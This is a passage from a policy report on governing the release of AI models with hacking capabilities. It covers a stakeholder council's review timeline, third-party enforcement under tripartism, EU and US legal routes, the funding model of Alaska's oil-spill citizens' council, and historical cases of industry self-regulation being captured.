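The example council's review should start automatically whenever a model passes a hacking threshold set in the statute, as at L4 of the Democracy Levels. If the developer or the White House could choose when to hold a review, the council might never see the most troubling models. A thirty-day review would match the period in Sahoo and colleagues' charter. Thirty days is also the longest period in the federal government's voluntary testing scheme, so the council could review a model while the government tests it.

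| Day | Step | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Filing | The developer submits its date, first customers, safeguards and test results. The chair has three days to reject an incomplete file |
| 1 to 12 | Questions | The five groups send questions by day 7. The developer answers with reasons by day 12, and the clock stops until it does |
| 13 to 17 | Assessments | Each group files its own view before it sees the others' |
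| 18 to 24 | Bargaining | Delegates trade dates, customers and safeguards. Any two delegates can put an option on the ballot |
| 25 | Vote | An option needs five of the nine votes. If it leaves less repair time than the statute normally requires, one of the five must come from the affected groups |
| 28 | Second vote | The council votes again, with no quorum, if the first vote settled nothing |
| 30 | Publication | The council publishes its decision, its reasons and any objections |

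The separate assessments are meant to keep the groups' judgements as independent as possible. If the hospitals have already heard the maintainers call a model safe, their agreement is weaker evidence that it is safe.

If two or more groups object by day 17 and the council still approves the release, general release waits another 14 days, until day 44. The council can also vote to delay a release by up to 60 days, but only once for each model, and it must name the repair or test that requires the delay. Without such a limit, a delay could become a permanent ban. Only an agency that answers to elected politicians, and whose decisions a developer can appeal, should be able to refuse a release permanently.

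Models that anyone can download need a stricter rule, since nobody can take the copies back. A developer should be allowed to publish one only if the council votes in favour, with support from at least one affected group, and should not gain permission because a deadline has passed. This comes close to a veto, and it burdens researchers and small firms that rely on free models.

An emergency exception has to allow both early access and a pause after release. If attackers are already using a flaw that the model could help to find, defenders can't wait for day 30. The chair, one official and one delegate from the affected groups should be able to give named defenders access within two days, for up to ten days. The same three should be able to pause access after a release if a safeguard fails, with a full vote within a week. The council should rehearse that pause every year in front of outside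 observers, which would meet the test that Rosenbacke and colleagues set. A deputy must also take over as soon as the chair's post is vacant, or one missing appointment could stop the process, as it did in California.

If the second vote also fails, named defenders should get the model on day 31 and everyone else should wait another 30 days. The agency then decides and publishes its reasons, which a court can review. The developer loses a month of general sales, so it has a reason to compromise, while hospitals and banks can still use the model to find flaws in their own systems. The affected groups might sometimes prefer this outcome to any deal on offer, but they could gain only a month by holding out. Officials might like a deadlock even more, because the decision would pass to an agency. But they could not cause one alone, because the developers' four votes plus one from either the hospitals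 or the maintainers are enough to settle the matter.

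## Letting groups complain, inspect and sue

Suppose the example council approves the release on the condition that hospitals get the model two weeks before everyone else and the developer keeps a filter that blocks requests for attack code. An agency would normally enforce these conditions. If it overlooked a breach, the groups that bargained for the conditions might never find out, and if they did, they could only protest. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposes a remedy called tripartism, in which a public interest group joins the agency and the developer as a third party.

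Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme gives the group the right to see all the information the regulator has, to take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and to sue or prosecute under the statute just as the regulator can. These rights depend on one another, because the group needs the records to know when to sue, and it is easy to ignore in negotiations if it can't sue. The scheme was designed mainly for enforcing rules that lawmakers have already settled, so it is better suited to enforcing the conditions of a release than to deciding whether to release a model.

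Ayres and Braithwaite's simplest example is workplace safety. A union's safety representative accompanies the inspector, attends the closing meeting, receives the report, and can take the case further if the inspector does nothing. Most Australian states had introduced something close to this by the early 1990s, and Victoria had 14,000 safety representatives and only 200 government inspectors. The third party can also be a business rather than a charity. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that car rental firms could help enforce rules on the quality of cars. Similarly, insurers that pay hospitals' claims after cyberattacks might help enforce rules on AI models that can hack.

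### Why cooperation can turn into capture

Ayres and Braithwaite start from a game devised by the political scientist John Scholz, in which a regulator wants a factory to remove sulphur from its emissions. The table gives the yearly results.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator enforces every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm pursues the goal of the rules | 100 tons removed, firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed, firm pays $4 million |
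| Firm evades the rules | 50 tons removed, firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed, firm pays $3 million |

Regardless of what the other does, the firm saves $1 million by evading, and the regulator removes another 25 tons by enforcing every rule. If they play only once, they therefore remove 75 tons for $3 million, although cooperation would have removed 100 tons for $2 million.

The regulator and the firm can escape this result if they expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose the regulator starts out flexible, enforces strictly for a year after any evasion, and becomes flexible again once the firm complies. A firm that evades for one year then saves $1 million that year but pays an extra $2 million the next. An agency cooperating with an AI developer might let it replace an outdated test with a better one.

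The conditions that help inspectors and companies cooperate also make capture easier. In a study of 96 Australian agencies, Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky found that agencies prosecuted less when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back repeatedly, and hired from the industry. An inspector who knows a company well can solve problems with it, but is also easier to befriend or bribe. Agencies often rotate inspectors or limit their discretion to prevent this, but both measures make cooperation harder. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and many of the people able to test their models have worked for them.

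In the Ayres and Braithwaite model, a captured regulator gives some weight to the firm's results as well as the public's. In a hypothetical example, each side scores 4 if both cooperate and 3 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it scores 0 and the other scores 5.

Suppose the regulator gives the firm's score a weight of 30 per cent and its own 70 per cent. Strict enforcement against an honest firm is worth 3.5 to the regulator, less than the 4 it gets by cooperating. Tolerating a cheat is worth 1.5, less than the 3 it gets by enforcing. The regulator therefore cooperates with honest firms and punishes cheats. If the firm's weight rises to 70 per cent, tolerating a cheat is worth 3.5, and the regulator stops punishing cheats. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that a little capture can be useful, because it makes a regulator consider the harm that pointless strictness does to a firm.

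### How a third party changes the payoffs

Suppose lax enforcement is worth 10 to the developer and winning over the regulator costs 6. Capture then leaves the developer 4 better off. If a public interest group can also sue, the developer has to win over the group too. If that costs another 5, the total is 11 and the developer would lose 1. Each further group with the right to sue raises the cost, because a lawsuit from any one of them can end the lax enforcement. Ayres and Braithwaite add that some activists can't be won over at any price, in which case the money spent on everyone else is wasted.

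The result depends heavily on the numbers. A group that relies on the developer's grants might cost only 2 to win over, and capture would still be profitable. Lax enforcement could also be worth far more than 10 to a frontier developer if it brought a launch forward by a month, while winning over a small charity would cost no more than before. Adding one poorly funded group to the negotiations therefore gives little protection on its own.

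Ayres and Braithwaite's further safeguard is contestable guardianship, in which rivals can replace a group that the firm has won over. They take the idea from economics, where a company with no competitors may still keep its prices low if another could easily enter the market. Similarly, a group's leaders have reason to stay loyal if another organisation could take over their role or their own members could vote them out. If the developer won over every existing group, its critics could start a new one.

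This works only if potential rivals can see what deals the group has made, but most people don't have to pay attention. Braithwaite once led the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations, which placed representatives on many government committees. Few consumers read the representatives' reports, but some staff, committee members and former representatives did, and that was enough to get a representative removed occasionally.

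On the example council, the small guild won the volunteer maintainers' seat over the large foundation. The foundation is still a rival for the seat, so it has good reason to watch the guild's dealings with the developer. Hospitals are more likely to have one dominant association that no other group could quickly replace. The statute could help by letting any organisation with enough hospital members apply for the role each year, and by requiring the current holder to publish every agreement it reaches with the developer.

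### Groups that fight too much or too little

A group that can sue can also undermine useful cooperation between the agency and the developer. If the agency lets the developer use a better test and a group sues because the law still requires the old one, the developer will do only what the rules require next time. The group's leaders may sue anyway, because a public fight attracts members and donations. Scholz's comparison of 34 American states gives this worry some support, because workplace safety enforcement was less effective where labour was more involved. But he measured involvement by complaints per worker, and weak enforcement may have caused the complaints.

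Ayres and Braithwaite reply that exclusion makes groups zealous. A group shut out of negotiations can offer its members little except publicity and symbolic victories, while one that takes part can deliver results. Excluded groups also can't tell which firms are cheating, so they sometimes attack honest ones. Lawsuits are expensive, and a zealous group would have to persuade a judge despite contrary evidence from both the regulator and the firm.

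Even a group's unreasonable demands can help balance the developer's. Suppose the law gives the developer 10 days to repair a broken filter. The developer wants 20, the regulator wants 10, and they settle on 15. If a group joins the negotiation and demands 4, the average of the three positions is just over 11, much closer to the legal limit.

The argument that information encourages restraint holds only if the group expects to deal with the developer again and its leaders will still be there to benefit. In a single round, with the scores used earlier, a group that shares the regulator's aims does better by enforcing strictly whether the developer is honest (5 instead of 4) or cheating (3 instead of 0), so knowing which it faces doesn't change its best move.

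Timid groups may be a bigger problem than zealous ones. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Joseph Rees's study of American worksites where committees of managers and workers took over routine safety inspections. The committees quickly agreed about most hazards, but in serious disputes managers sometimes announced what the rules required without giving reasons, and the workers gave way. Ayres and Braithwaite think groups will probably need salaried lawyers before they take many employers to court.

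Critics doubt that the scheme would work widely. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate how subtly interest groups influence regulation. *Empowering Stakeholders* argues that such collaboration requires, at a minimum, a local issue, groups that are willing to cooperate, and a process that lets mainstream groups exclude fringe ones. Releasing a frontier model is not a local issue. Excluding fringe groups would also weaken contestable guardianship, because the group that mainstream members find most annoying may be best placed to replace them.

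### Complaints under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act lets almost anyone complain, but not about the matters that would concern the example council most. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products on sale. Complainants need no specific interest in the case, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 85*, the authority must take the complaint into account, which is a much weaker duty than having to act on it.

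The act treats general-purpose models separately from the AI systems that companies build with them. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the models, and the Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of model providers. These duties include assessing and reducing the serious risks of the most advanced models. A hospital could therefore complain about a developer's chatbot, because it is a system built on the developer's own model, but not about the developer's failure to assess whether the model could help attackers.

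Only a downstream provider, meaning a company that builds an AI system on someone else's model, has a formal right to complain about breaches of those duties. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires the complainant to give its name, explain why it qualifies, and provide enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that the accused company can see the file when it defends itself. A small software firm may hesitate to accuse the supplier its product depends on. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports, but only from people with a professional connection to a provider.

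A hospital association would have to act indirectly. The European Commission's *Recital 162* says that the AI Office can also investigate on its own initiative or when a national authority asks. The association could therefore lobby its national authority, or ask a company that sells hospitals an AI product to complain, but neither would have to agree.

Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand access to a model's source code and its weights, the numbers that training produces. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Before closing a case that began with a downstream provider's complaint, it must hear the complainant. But the accused developer has the right to see the file and the complainant doesn't, whereas Ayres and Braithwaite would give the complainant the regulator's information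 too. The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, but they must keep what they learn confidential, so a hospital association couldn't use them as its own inspectors.

More outside monitors would be useful because the AI Office's evaluation unit is small, with 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

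Consumer organisations may also be able to sue under Directive 2020/1828, which the AI Act amended. The directive lets organisations approved by a member state sue on behalf of consumers, and they can ask a court to stop a breach without proving that any individual has lost money. This is the closest European law comes to the third right in tripartism, but it protects people only as consumers and does not cover hospitals. A court would have to decide whether a developer's failure to assess hacking risks harms consumers' collective interests when the likely victims include patients who have never used the model.

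Kaminski and Malgieri want to give affected groups a right to contest AI systems already in use, and a challenge could affect a system's design or whether it stays in use. Groups could also jointly exercise rights that their members now hold as individuals. These rights suit cases like a hiring system that rejects identifiable applicants. They are harder to apply to a model that can be used for hacking, because the people at risk can't point to a decision the model made about them.

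### American officials and courts

California and New York leave enforcement of their frontier AI laws to public officials. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the state's law, SB 53, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. The law also protects employees who report safety concerns from retaliation. But it doesn't let a hospital sue a developer that ignores its own published safety framework.

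New York's RAISE Act also leaves enforcement to the attorney general and gives private groups no right to sue. If an attorney general decides not to act, affected groups can complain publicly or campaign for a different attorney general. As Brookings notes, the bill that legislators passed in June 2025 set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law cut these to $1 million and $3 million.

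The US Constitution would limit a federal law that gave groups the regulator's right to sue, because Congress can't excuse a plaintiff in federal court from showing an injury. The injury must be concrete and must have already happened or be imminent, the defendant must have caused it, and the court must be able to remedy it. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), conservationists challenged American support for projects abroad under the Endangered Species Act, which allows "any person" to sue. Two of them said they hoped to return to the animals' habitats someday, but the Supreme Court ruled that this vague hope did not make their injury imminent.

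Fear of a future attack is also unlikely to be enough. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and campaigners feared that the government would intercept their calls to people abroad, and had paid for precautions. The Court held that their fear rested on a chain of guesses and that they couldn't create an injury by spending money to avoid one. A hospital that sued before a model's release would similarly have to argue that an attacker would get the model, choose that hospital and break in, and the cost of extra security staff might not count as an injury.

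Even a proven breach of the law may not be enough to support a private lawsuit. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. Only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses could claim damages for the false label. By the same reasoning, a developer that switched off a required filter for a month might face no private lawsuit if nobody could show that an attacker had taken advantage.

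After an attack, the hospital has clearly been harmed, but it must still connect the attack to the model. The best evidence may be in the developer's usage logs, so a right to inspect records would help the hospital use its right to sue.

Environmental groups can show injury more easily because pollution usually affects a particular place. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), people who lived near a South Carolina river had stopped swimming and fishing there because a company was discharging mercury into it. The Supreme Court accepted that as an injury. The groups sued under the Clean Water Act, which requires private plaintiffs to give 60 days' notice and generally blocks their suit if the government is already pursuing the violation in court. Civil penalties go to the Treasury, so groups have less reason to sue for money.

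Groups could also avoid the federal rule by suing in state court, because each state sets its own requirements for bringing a case. California already lets employees sue employers for some labour-law penalties that the state could otherwise collect. It could give approved groups a similar right under SB 53.

### Writing conditions that a group can enforce

The example council's statute could borrow from both tripartism and the Clean Water Act. A delegate from the affected groups would attend the agency's inspections and receive its reports. If a group complained about a breach, the agency would have 10 days to act or explain why not, since the Act's 60 days could be longer than the whole dispute. After that, the group could ask a court to order the developer to comply, unless the agency had already sued. The group could recover its legal costs but not collect penalties. It would have to publish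 any settlement and give the other groups time to object, so the developer couldn't quietly pay it to drop the case.

The wording of each release condition would affect who could enforce it. If the developer promised named hospitals access two weeks early and didn't provide it, those hospitals would have lost something definite and could probably sue in federal court. A promise to keep a filter protects everyone, so hospitals might not be able to sue over it until after an attack. The council should therefore write its conditions as promises to particular organisations wherever it can. For example, it could require the developer to send each hospital association a monthly test result for the filter. The Supreme Court held in *FEC v. Akins* (1998) that voters could sue over information that the law entitled them to see, but under *TransUnion* the association would probably also need to show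 how the missing result had harmed its members. A hospital that had kept a vulnerable system online because it assumed the filter was working would have a reasonable case.

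## Paying for the body and giving it access to secret information

A hospital association can't make much use of a monthly test result if it can't pay anyone to interpret it or can't tell whether the developer left out the worrying parts. Without money and information, a delegate usually has to rely on the company's own account of its model when voting. A citizens' council in Alaska has faced both problems since 1990, and it gets nearly all its income from the industry it watches.

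### A citizens' council that an oil company pays for

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. According to the act's findings, now in the U.S. Code title *Navigation and Navigable Waters*, many people believed that complacency among the companies and the officials who monitored them contributed to the spill. Congress wanted to remedy this by involving local citizens, as was done at the Sullom Voe oil terminal in Shetland.

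The Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council (PWSRCAC) has 19 member organisations, including towns that the spill affected and Alaska Native, fishing, environmental and tourism groups. No oil company has a seat, and government agencies attend without a vote.

The council is slightly older than the Act. In February 1990 it signed a contract with Alyeska, the company that runs the Valdez oil terminal and the pipeline that supplies it. PWSRCAC's *Contract between the Council and Alyeska* promises the council "absolute independence", access to Alyeska's facilities and yearly funding. PWSRCAC's *1990 financial statement* (1990) puts that funding at a minimum of $2 million a year.

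Congress let this contract take the place of a council that the Act would otherwise have set up, provided the president certifies each year that the group is broadly representative and serves the Act's goals. The Coast Guard now handles the certification, and early in 2026 it asked for comments on renewing it until February 2027 (U.S. Coast Guard, *Application for Recertification of Prince William Sound Regional Citizens’ Advisory Council*, 2026).

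If Alyeska stopped paying, the contract would no longer satisfy the Act, and the Act's own scheme would apply. The terminal and tanker owners would then have to fund a council, and the government's approval of their oil spill plans would last only while they funded it. Refusing to pay could therefore cost the companies much more than funding the council does.

The contract also has a disadvantage for the council. Under the Act's own scheme, federal agencies must consult the council before they act on the terminal, and a joint body of industry and government officials must explain in writing within five days why it rejected a recommendation. While the contract is in force, the Act treats these duties as met. With or without the contract, the council can only advise, and the Act bars any council it creates from suing except over a contract.

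The board approved spending of $5.5 million for the year to June 2027, according to PWSRCAC's *Minutes Annual Board Meeting* (2026). It expects about $4.5 million from Alyeska and will cover most of the gap with money from earlier years. PWSRCAC's *Financial Statements* (2025) show that Alyeska supplied 97 per cent of revenue in the year to June 2025. The council ended that year with net assets of $1.6 million, enough for about four and a half months of spending. Alyeska may audit the council's work.

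The money lets the council collect its own evidence. Since 1993 it has tested mussels and sediment for oil pollution, so it doesn't have to rely on Alyeska's figures. When a new chemical for dispersing spills replaced the old one in Alaska's stockpile, public information didn't show how their ingredients differed. The council set aside $75,000 a year for two years to analyse the new one, according to PWSRCAC's *Long Range Planning* (2026). But it put off a $13,200 plan to measure benzene, a toxic vapour, near the terminal, partly for lack of funds.

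The council has won some expensive precautions. The 1990 Act required two escort vessels only for single-hulled tankers, which the shipping companies were replacing. The council campaigned to keep escorts for double-hulled tankers too, and Congress made them compulsory in 2010. All 53 tankers that Alyeska loaded in the first three months of 2026 had escorts. More recently, the council's lobbyists in Washington helped win an exemption that local fishing boats needed to take part in spill training and response. Alyeska wanted the exemption too, so this win is weaker evidence of the council's influence.

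The council has had less success in a dispute about the terminal's storage tanks. The tanks stand in walled areas with a liner underneath, which should keep leaking oil out of the groundwater. The council's board and staff ranked the liner first among their possible projects for the year to June 2027. Alyeska plans to test the liner by letting rainwater collect inside the walls and measuring any loss. At the May 2026 meeting, one director doubted that this would be precise enough and asked about adding a tracer to the water. Alyeska's vice-president replied that the company had considered a tracer but not pursued it. The council can hire its own experts and publish their objections, but the state regulator decides whether the test is good enough.

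Alyeska and the council recently agreed another three years of funding, and Alyeska has also asked for a code of conduct agreement. The council's members already sign a code each year, and the request may concern only courtesy. Even so, the council has reason to be careful about both agreements because it negotiates them with the same company.

### Who can cut the money

| Source of money | Who can cut it | Likely reason |
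|---|---|---|
| Compulsory levy on developers | The legislature | Developers lobby for a lower rate |
| Public budget | The legislature, usually every year | A general shortage of money |
| Voluntary contributions | Each contributor | A report that a contributor dislikes |
| Endowment | Nobody directly, though investments can lose value | A fall in the markets |

A developer can't legally refuse a levy, so the council can criticise one company without losing that company's money. As Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, bank supervisors are funded by the state or a levy for this reason. The industry as a whole could still capture a council that depends on its fees, but developers would have to persuade legislators to reduce the levy.

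Public budgets are less secure than they look. In 2026 a $24 million legal settlement went into the account that pays for Alaska's oil spill prevention agency. PWSRCAC's minutes describe how the state House then tried to divert $12 million of it to other spending, while the Senate proposed using another $12 million to upgrade fuel tanks in rural communities. In May the council's lobbyist expected only the fuel tank spending to survive. The legislature wanted the money because it was short of funds, and nobody had accused the agency of doing poor work.

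Contributors have the most power when their contributions are voluntary, because they can let an agreement lapse without giving a reason. In Alaska, they have less power because a compulsory scheme applies if there is no contract. A legislature could copy this for AI, but a developer could respond by no longer selling a model in the United States, whereas the oil companies can't move their pipeline.

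An endowment offers the most independence but needs a great deal of money at the start. If the example council spent 4 per cent of its endowment each year, a $10 million budget would require an endowment of $250 million. An endowed council would also never need to ask for money again, so it would be hard to discipline if it stopped consulting anyone. For the example council, a levy with a reserve is the better choice.

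### Four levels of access

By May 2026, Alyeska had answered the information requests needed for the council's current projects, but the council's strategic plan still includes pressing the company for "timely and responsive information". Alaskans can collect mussels without Alyeska's help, but the example council would depend on its statute for access to the developer's evaluation results.

| Level | Who has access | What they see |
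|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Everyone | What the developer tested, the main results and the questions still open |
| Confidential file | Delegates and named advisers, under a confidentiality agreement | Results for each kind of target, proposed customers, safeguards and past failures |
| Cleared representatives | One or two people from each affected group, with security clearance | Unrepaired flaws and relevant classified test results |
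| Independent technical staff | The council's own testers | The model itself, with and without safeguards, and the records of the developer's tests |

The council's testers should check the public summary against the full results and say publicly whether it is fair. The developer should have to give a reason for each omission and a date when it will end. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar rule for records of decisions about AI, under which officials could classify a record's contents but not hide its existence.

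Developers have four of the example council's nine votes, so rivals of the company under review will be voting too. Those rivals shouldn't see its trade secrets. They could base their votes on the public summary and the testers' conclusions, while the agencies and affected groups see the confidential file.

If the government could refuse security clearance without explanation, it would in effect choose the delegates. The statute should require a decision on clearance within a fixed time, allow an appeal, and let the group send a cleared deputy in the meantime.

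In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access equivalent to an employee's. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. The council's testers would need similar access. But the plan lacks the escalation steps and stop power that Rosenbacke and colleagues want for an outside supervisor, and it doesn't protect the evaluators' pay from the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all participating developers pay into a common fund run by an independent body.

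Neither company appears to have offered comparable access to hospitals, software maintainers or any other affected group. These groups could still benefit if the evaluators were free to answer their questions. But an evaluator with an employee's access may also have an employee's duty of confidentiality, which would prevent the evaluator from warning a hospital that its equipment was at risk.

### What a delegate can't tell the members

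Suppose the hospitals' cleared representative learns that the model can break into a common brand of infusion pump, a device that delivers drugs to patients, and the manufacturer has no fix yet. If the representative tells 3,000 hospitals, an attacker will probably hear about it. But if the representative stays silent, nobody can ask those hospitals how many pumps they have or how long they could manage without them, and the council includes hospitals largely because they know such things.

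Secrecy also makes it harder for members to control their delegate. If they ask for a five-week delay and their delegate accepts three weeks, the delegate may have learned from secret information that a repair is nearly ready, or may have given in to the developer. The members can't tell which, so they don't know whether to recall the delegate.

Members can deal with part of this by giving conditional instructions before anyone opens the file. They might choose three weeks if the model threatens only office computers, and six if it threatens equipment connected to patients. The delegate can then apply the instructions without revealing which condition was met. This works less well when the file contains something nobody foresaw.

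Delegates can also hide a sensitive question among ordinary ones. The hospitals' delegate could ask every hospital how long it would take to repair 20 types of equipment, including infusion pumps. Running the same survey every few months, whether or not a model was under review, would be safer still, because nobody could infer from its timing that a review was under way.

If a delegate needs advice on a specific flaw, the members could elect a small panel of hospital security managers with clearance. A panel of five can correct a delegate's mistakes, but it adds five people who could leak secrets. Large hospitals may also be overrepresented, since they are more likely to have managers with time to serve.

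Secrecy about a flaw should end once most users have installed the repair, or after a fixed period unless the agency extends it. The council would then publish what the delegate knew and how the delegate voted. By then members could no longer change the release, but they could still decide whether to keep the delegate. Trade secrets may need to stay secret longer, but they seldom prevent a delegate from discussing repair times.

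### A budget for the example council

If the example council reviews six models a year, its yearly budget could plausibly be nearly twice that of the Alaskan council, mainly because AI testers are expensive.

| Item | Basis | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 8 people at $375,000, including benefits | $3.00m |
| Other staff | 10 people at $180,000, including benefits | $1.80m |
| Grants to affected groups | 5 groups at $300,000 | $1.50m |
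| Stipends | 10 people for 60 days at $600 | $0.36m |
| Computing and outside tests | About $333,000 for each review | $2.00m |
| Secure offices and systems | Fixed cost | $1.00m |
| Travel, meetings and legal advice | Fixed cost | $0.34m |
| Total | | $10.00m |

Each grant would pay for a full-time specialist and for consulting members. The stipends would go to one representative and one deputy from each of the five affected groups, while developers and agencies would pay their own delegates. The Oil Pollution Act's scheme pays council members only travel expenses. That may be enough for volunteers who attend a few meetings a year, but few volunteer maintainers could give up 60 days of paid work.

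Every developer that sells a model above the statute's hacking threshold would pay the levy. They would split a quarter of the budget equally and the rest in proportion to their revenue from such models:

Payment = ($2.5 million ÷ number of developers) + ($7.5 million × the developer's share of total revenue)

The developers should pay once a year, in advance. If they paid for each review instead, the council would earn more when they released more models, and a long delay could cost it money.

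The table applies the formula to five imaginary developers, and then shows what happens if the largest leaves the market.

| Developer | Share of revenue | Normal payment | Payment if A leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $3.500m | None |
| B | 30% | $2.750m | $4.375m |
| C | 15% | $1.625m | $2.500m |
| D | 10% | $1.250m | $1.875m |
| E | 5% | $0.875m | $1.250m |

The council would lose 35 per cent of its income until it could recalculate the levy. The other developers' bills would then rise by 43 to 59 per cent, which they would resent. But if B earned $10 billion a year from these models, its new bill would still be less than 0.05 per cent of that revenue.

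If A stayed in the market but refused to pay, a court case might long delay any increase in the other companies' bills. A reserve of $5 million would cover A's share for about 17 months. The legislature should lend the council this reserve at the start and recover it through the levy, since a new council would otherwise be weakest during its first reviews. Permission to sell a model should also depend on payment, as approval of oil spill plans does under the Act's own scheme. If so many developers left that one company would have to pay more than half the budget, public money should cover the excess.

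If A left, the council would therefore still have enough money to operate, but it could lose access to A's evaluation results. As long as A sells models in the United States, the council can refuse to start a review until the file is complete. If A moved abroad and published a model for anyone to download, the council's testers could still examine it, but attackers would get it at the same time.

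## How industry self-regulation is captured and how to detect it

A secure levy stops a developer from punishing the example council by cutting its budget, but an industry can capture a body without controlling its funding. The risk is greatest in a self-regulatory organisation, where the supervised firms also supply board members, staff and most of the information. American industries have run such bodies since the 1930s, and there is good evidence from several of them of how capture happened and what outsiders could have noticed earlier.

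### Seven routes and their signs

| Route | How it works | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Firms choose the people who judge them, or choose whoever does the choosing | Public seats that industry members help to fill |
| Fees | The body avoids upsetting its largest payers | Big payers get lighter penalties for similar faults |
| Revolving employment | Staff expect their next job to be at a firm they oversee | Many senior staff join such firms soon after leaving |
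| Information | The body knows only what firms tell it | Few of its findings come from data it collected itself |
| Agenda | Firms decide what the body discusses | Outsiders' complaints never reach a vote |
| Threats to leave | Firms say they will quit or move abroad | Rules get weaker after a threat, with no new evidence |
| Rules against competitors | Members write the conditions for joining | Newcomers wait longer, or face conditions that aren't in the rules |

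None of these signs proves capture. A firm that pays a third of the body's budget and rarely gets fined may behave well. To tell good behaviour from capture, an auditor needs a measure of conduct that the body didn't produce. If independent testers find 12 broken safeguards each at the largest and smallest developers, but the body penalises the largest three times and the smallest nine times, different conduct is unlikely to explain the gap. The auditor should still check whether the faults were equally serious.

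The routes to capture also reinforce one another. A body that depends on firms' data needs people who can interpret that data, and most of those people will have worked for the firms.

### Industry codes in the Depression

In June 1933 Congress let American industries draw up codes of fair competition, which set minimum wages and maximum hours and often restricted production and prices. A new federal agency, the National Recovery Administration (NRA), approved the codes, and a code authority in each industry ran them. *State Capacity and Economic Intervention in the Early New Deal* (Skocpol and Finegold, 1982) reports that more than 500 codes eventually covered about 96 per cent of American industry.

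Labour had representatives on fewer than 10 per cent of the first code authorities, and consumers on 2 per cent. The government's own representatives did little to balance this, because a board of leading industrialists usually nominated them. Most of the officials who negotiated the codes also came from business, sometimes from the very industry they were negotiating with.

The radio industry's code is a typical example. The National Association of Broadcasters, which submitted it, represented about 45 per cent of stations but over 83 per cent of the business, according to the National Recovery Administration (NRA)'s *Code of Fair Competition for the Radio Broadcasting Industry* (1933). Most stations were therefore outside the group that proposed their rules. Nine days before President Roosevelt approved the code, the NRA's Consumers' Advisory Board asked for a consumer seat on the code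 authority, according to the association's *NAB Reports* (1933). The board could recommend a seat and suggest someone to fill it, but it could not appoint anyone.

A seat would have been of little use to consumers without expert help. Frances Perkins, Roosevelt's labour secretary, said in a reminiscence held by Columbia University that labour representatives could tell how a code would affect workers. She said that "a bunch of good-hearted consumers" could not judge its effect on consumers, so their committee needed its own economist. The government was not much better informed. Skocpol and Finegold explain that it knew little more about how industries worked than it had during the First World War, and that the trade associations held most of the figures.

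Codes that fixed prices also protected established firms from cheaper competitors. In 1934 a New Jersey tailor, Jacob Maged, went to jail for charging 35 cents to press a suit when the code price was 40 cents.

Business leaders controlled the codes but did not get the recovery they wanted. Large firms fought small ones, chain stores fought independents, and some companies received conflicting orders under overlapping codes. By the summer of 1934, the leaders of the cotton textile association saw that someone with up-to-date statistics needed to order production cuts before stocks piled up. But that job might go to a government expert, which the manufacturers would not accept.

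Skocpol and Finegold blame the government's lack of experienced administrators. They contrast the codes with the farm programme that Congress passed the same spring, which the government had much more capacity to run. The farm programme helped to raise farm prices, and Congress quickly replaced it after the Supreme Court struck it down. The Court also ended the industrial codes, in May 1935, but Congress did not revive them. Capable officials made the farm programme work, but it is weaker evidence that expertise prevents capture. It worked mainly for the best-organised farmers, and commercial farmers later used it to defeat challenges from poorer people in agriculture.

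### The dealers who policed Nasdaq

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) began regulating American brokerage firms in 1939, under a 1938 law. From 1971 it also owned a stock market, Nasdaq, where dealers called market makers offered to buy each share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, called the spread, was income for dealers and a cost for investors.

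The SEC (1996) found that dealers had widely followed a convention of quoting many shares only in quarters of a dollar. This made the smallest possible spread on those shares 25 cents instead of 12.5, so an investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them at that spread would have lost $250 instead of $125. Other dealers sometimes intimidated those who broke the convention.

The NASD had known about the problem since at least 1990. In 1993 *Forbes* reported that dealers were angrily phoning colleagues who narrowed their spreads, and a senior NASD executive told other managers that this was probably true. The NASD still did not investigate. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, published a study suggesting that dealers were tacitly colluding. According to the SEC's full report, the NASD responded with public denials and research meant to discredit the study.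 One of its contracts with an outside economist let the NASD pay $1,000 to block publication of the results.

Dealers had several ways to influence the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). Its by-laws guaranteed member firms a majority on the board. Staff who wanted to discipline a firm first needed permission from a committee of industry members, and the same committee then judged the case. An automated trading system forced dealers to honour their quotes on small orders, and proposals to restrict it often came from trade associations that the dealers controlled.

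The New York committee, whose members came largely from dealers' firms, also reviewed applications to join the NASD. From 1993 it encouraged close scrutiny of applicants who seemed likely to use the automated system heavily. Some waited a long time, and others had to accept restrictions that had no basis in the NASD's rules.

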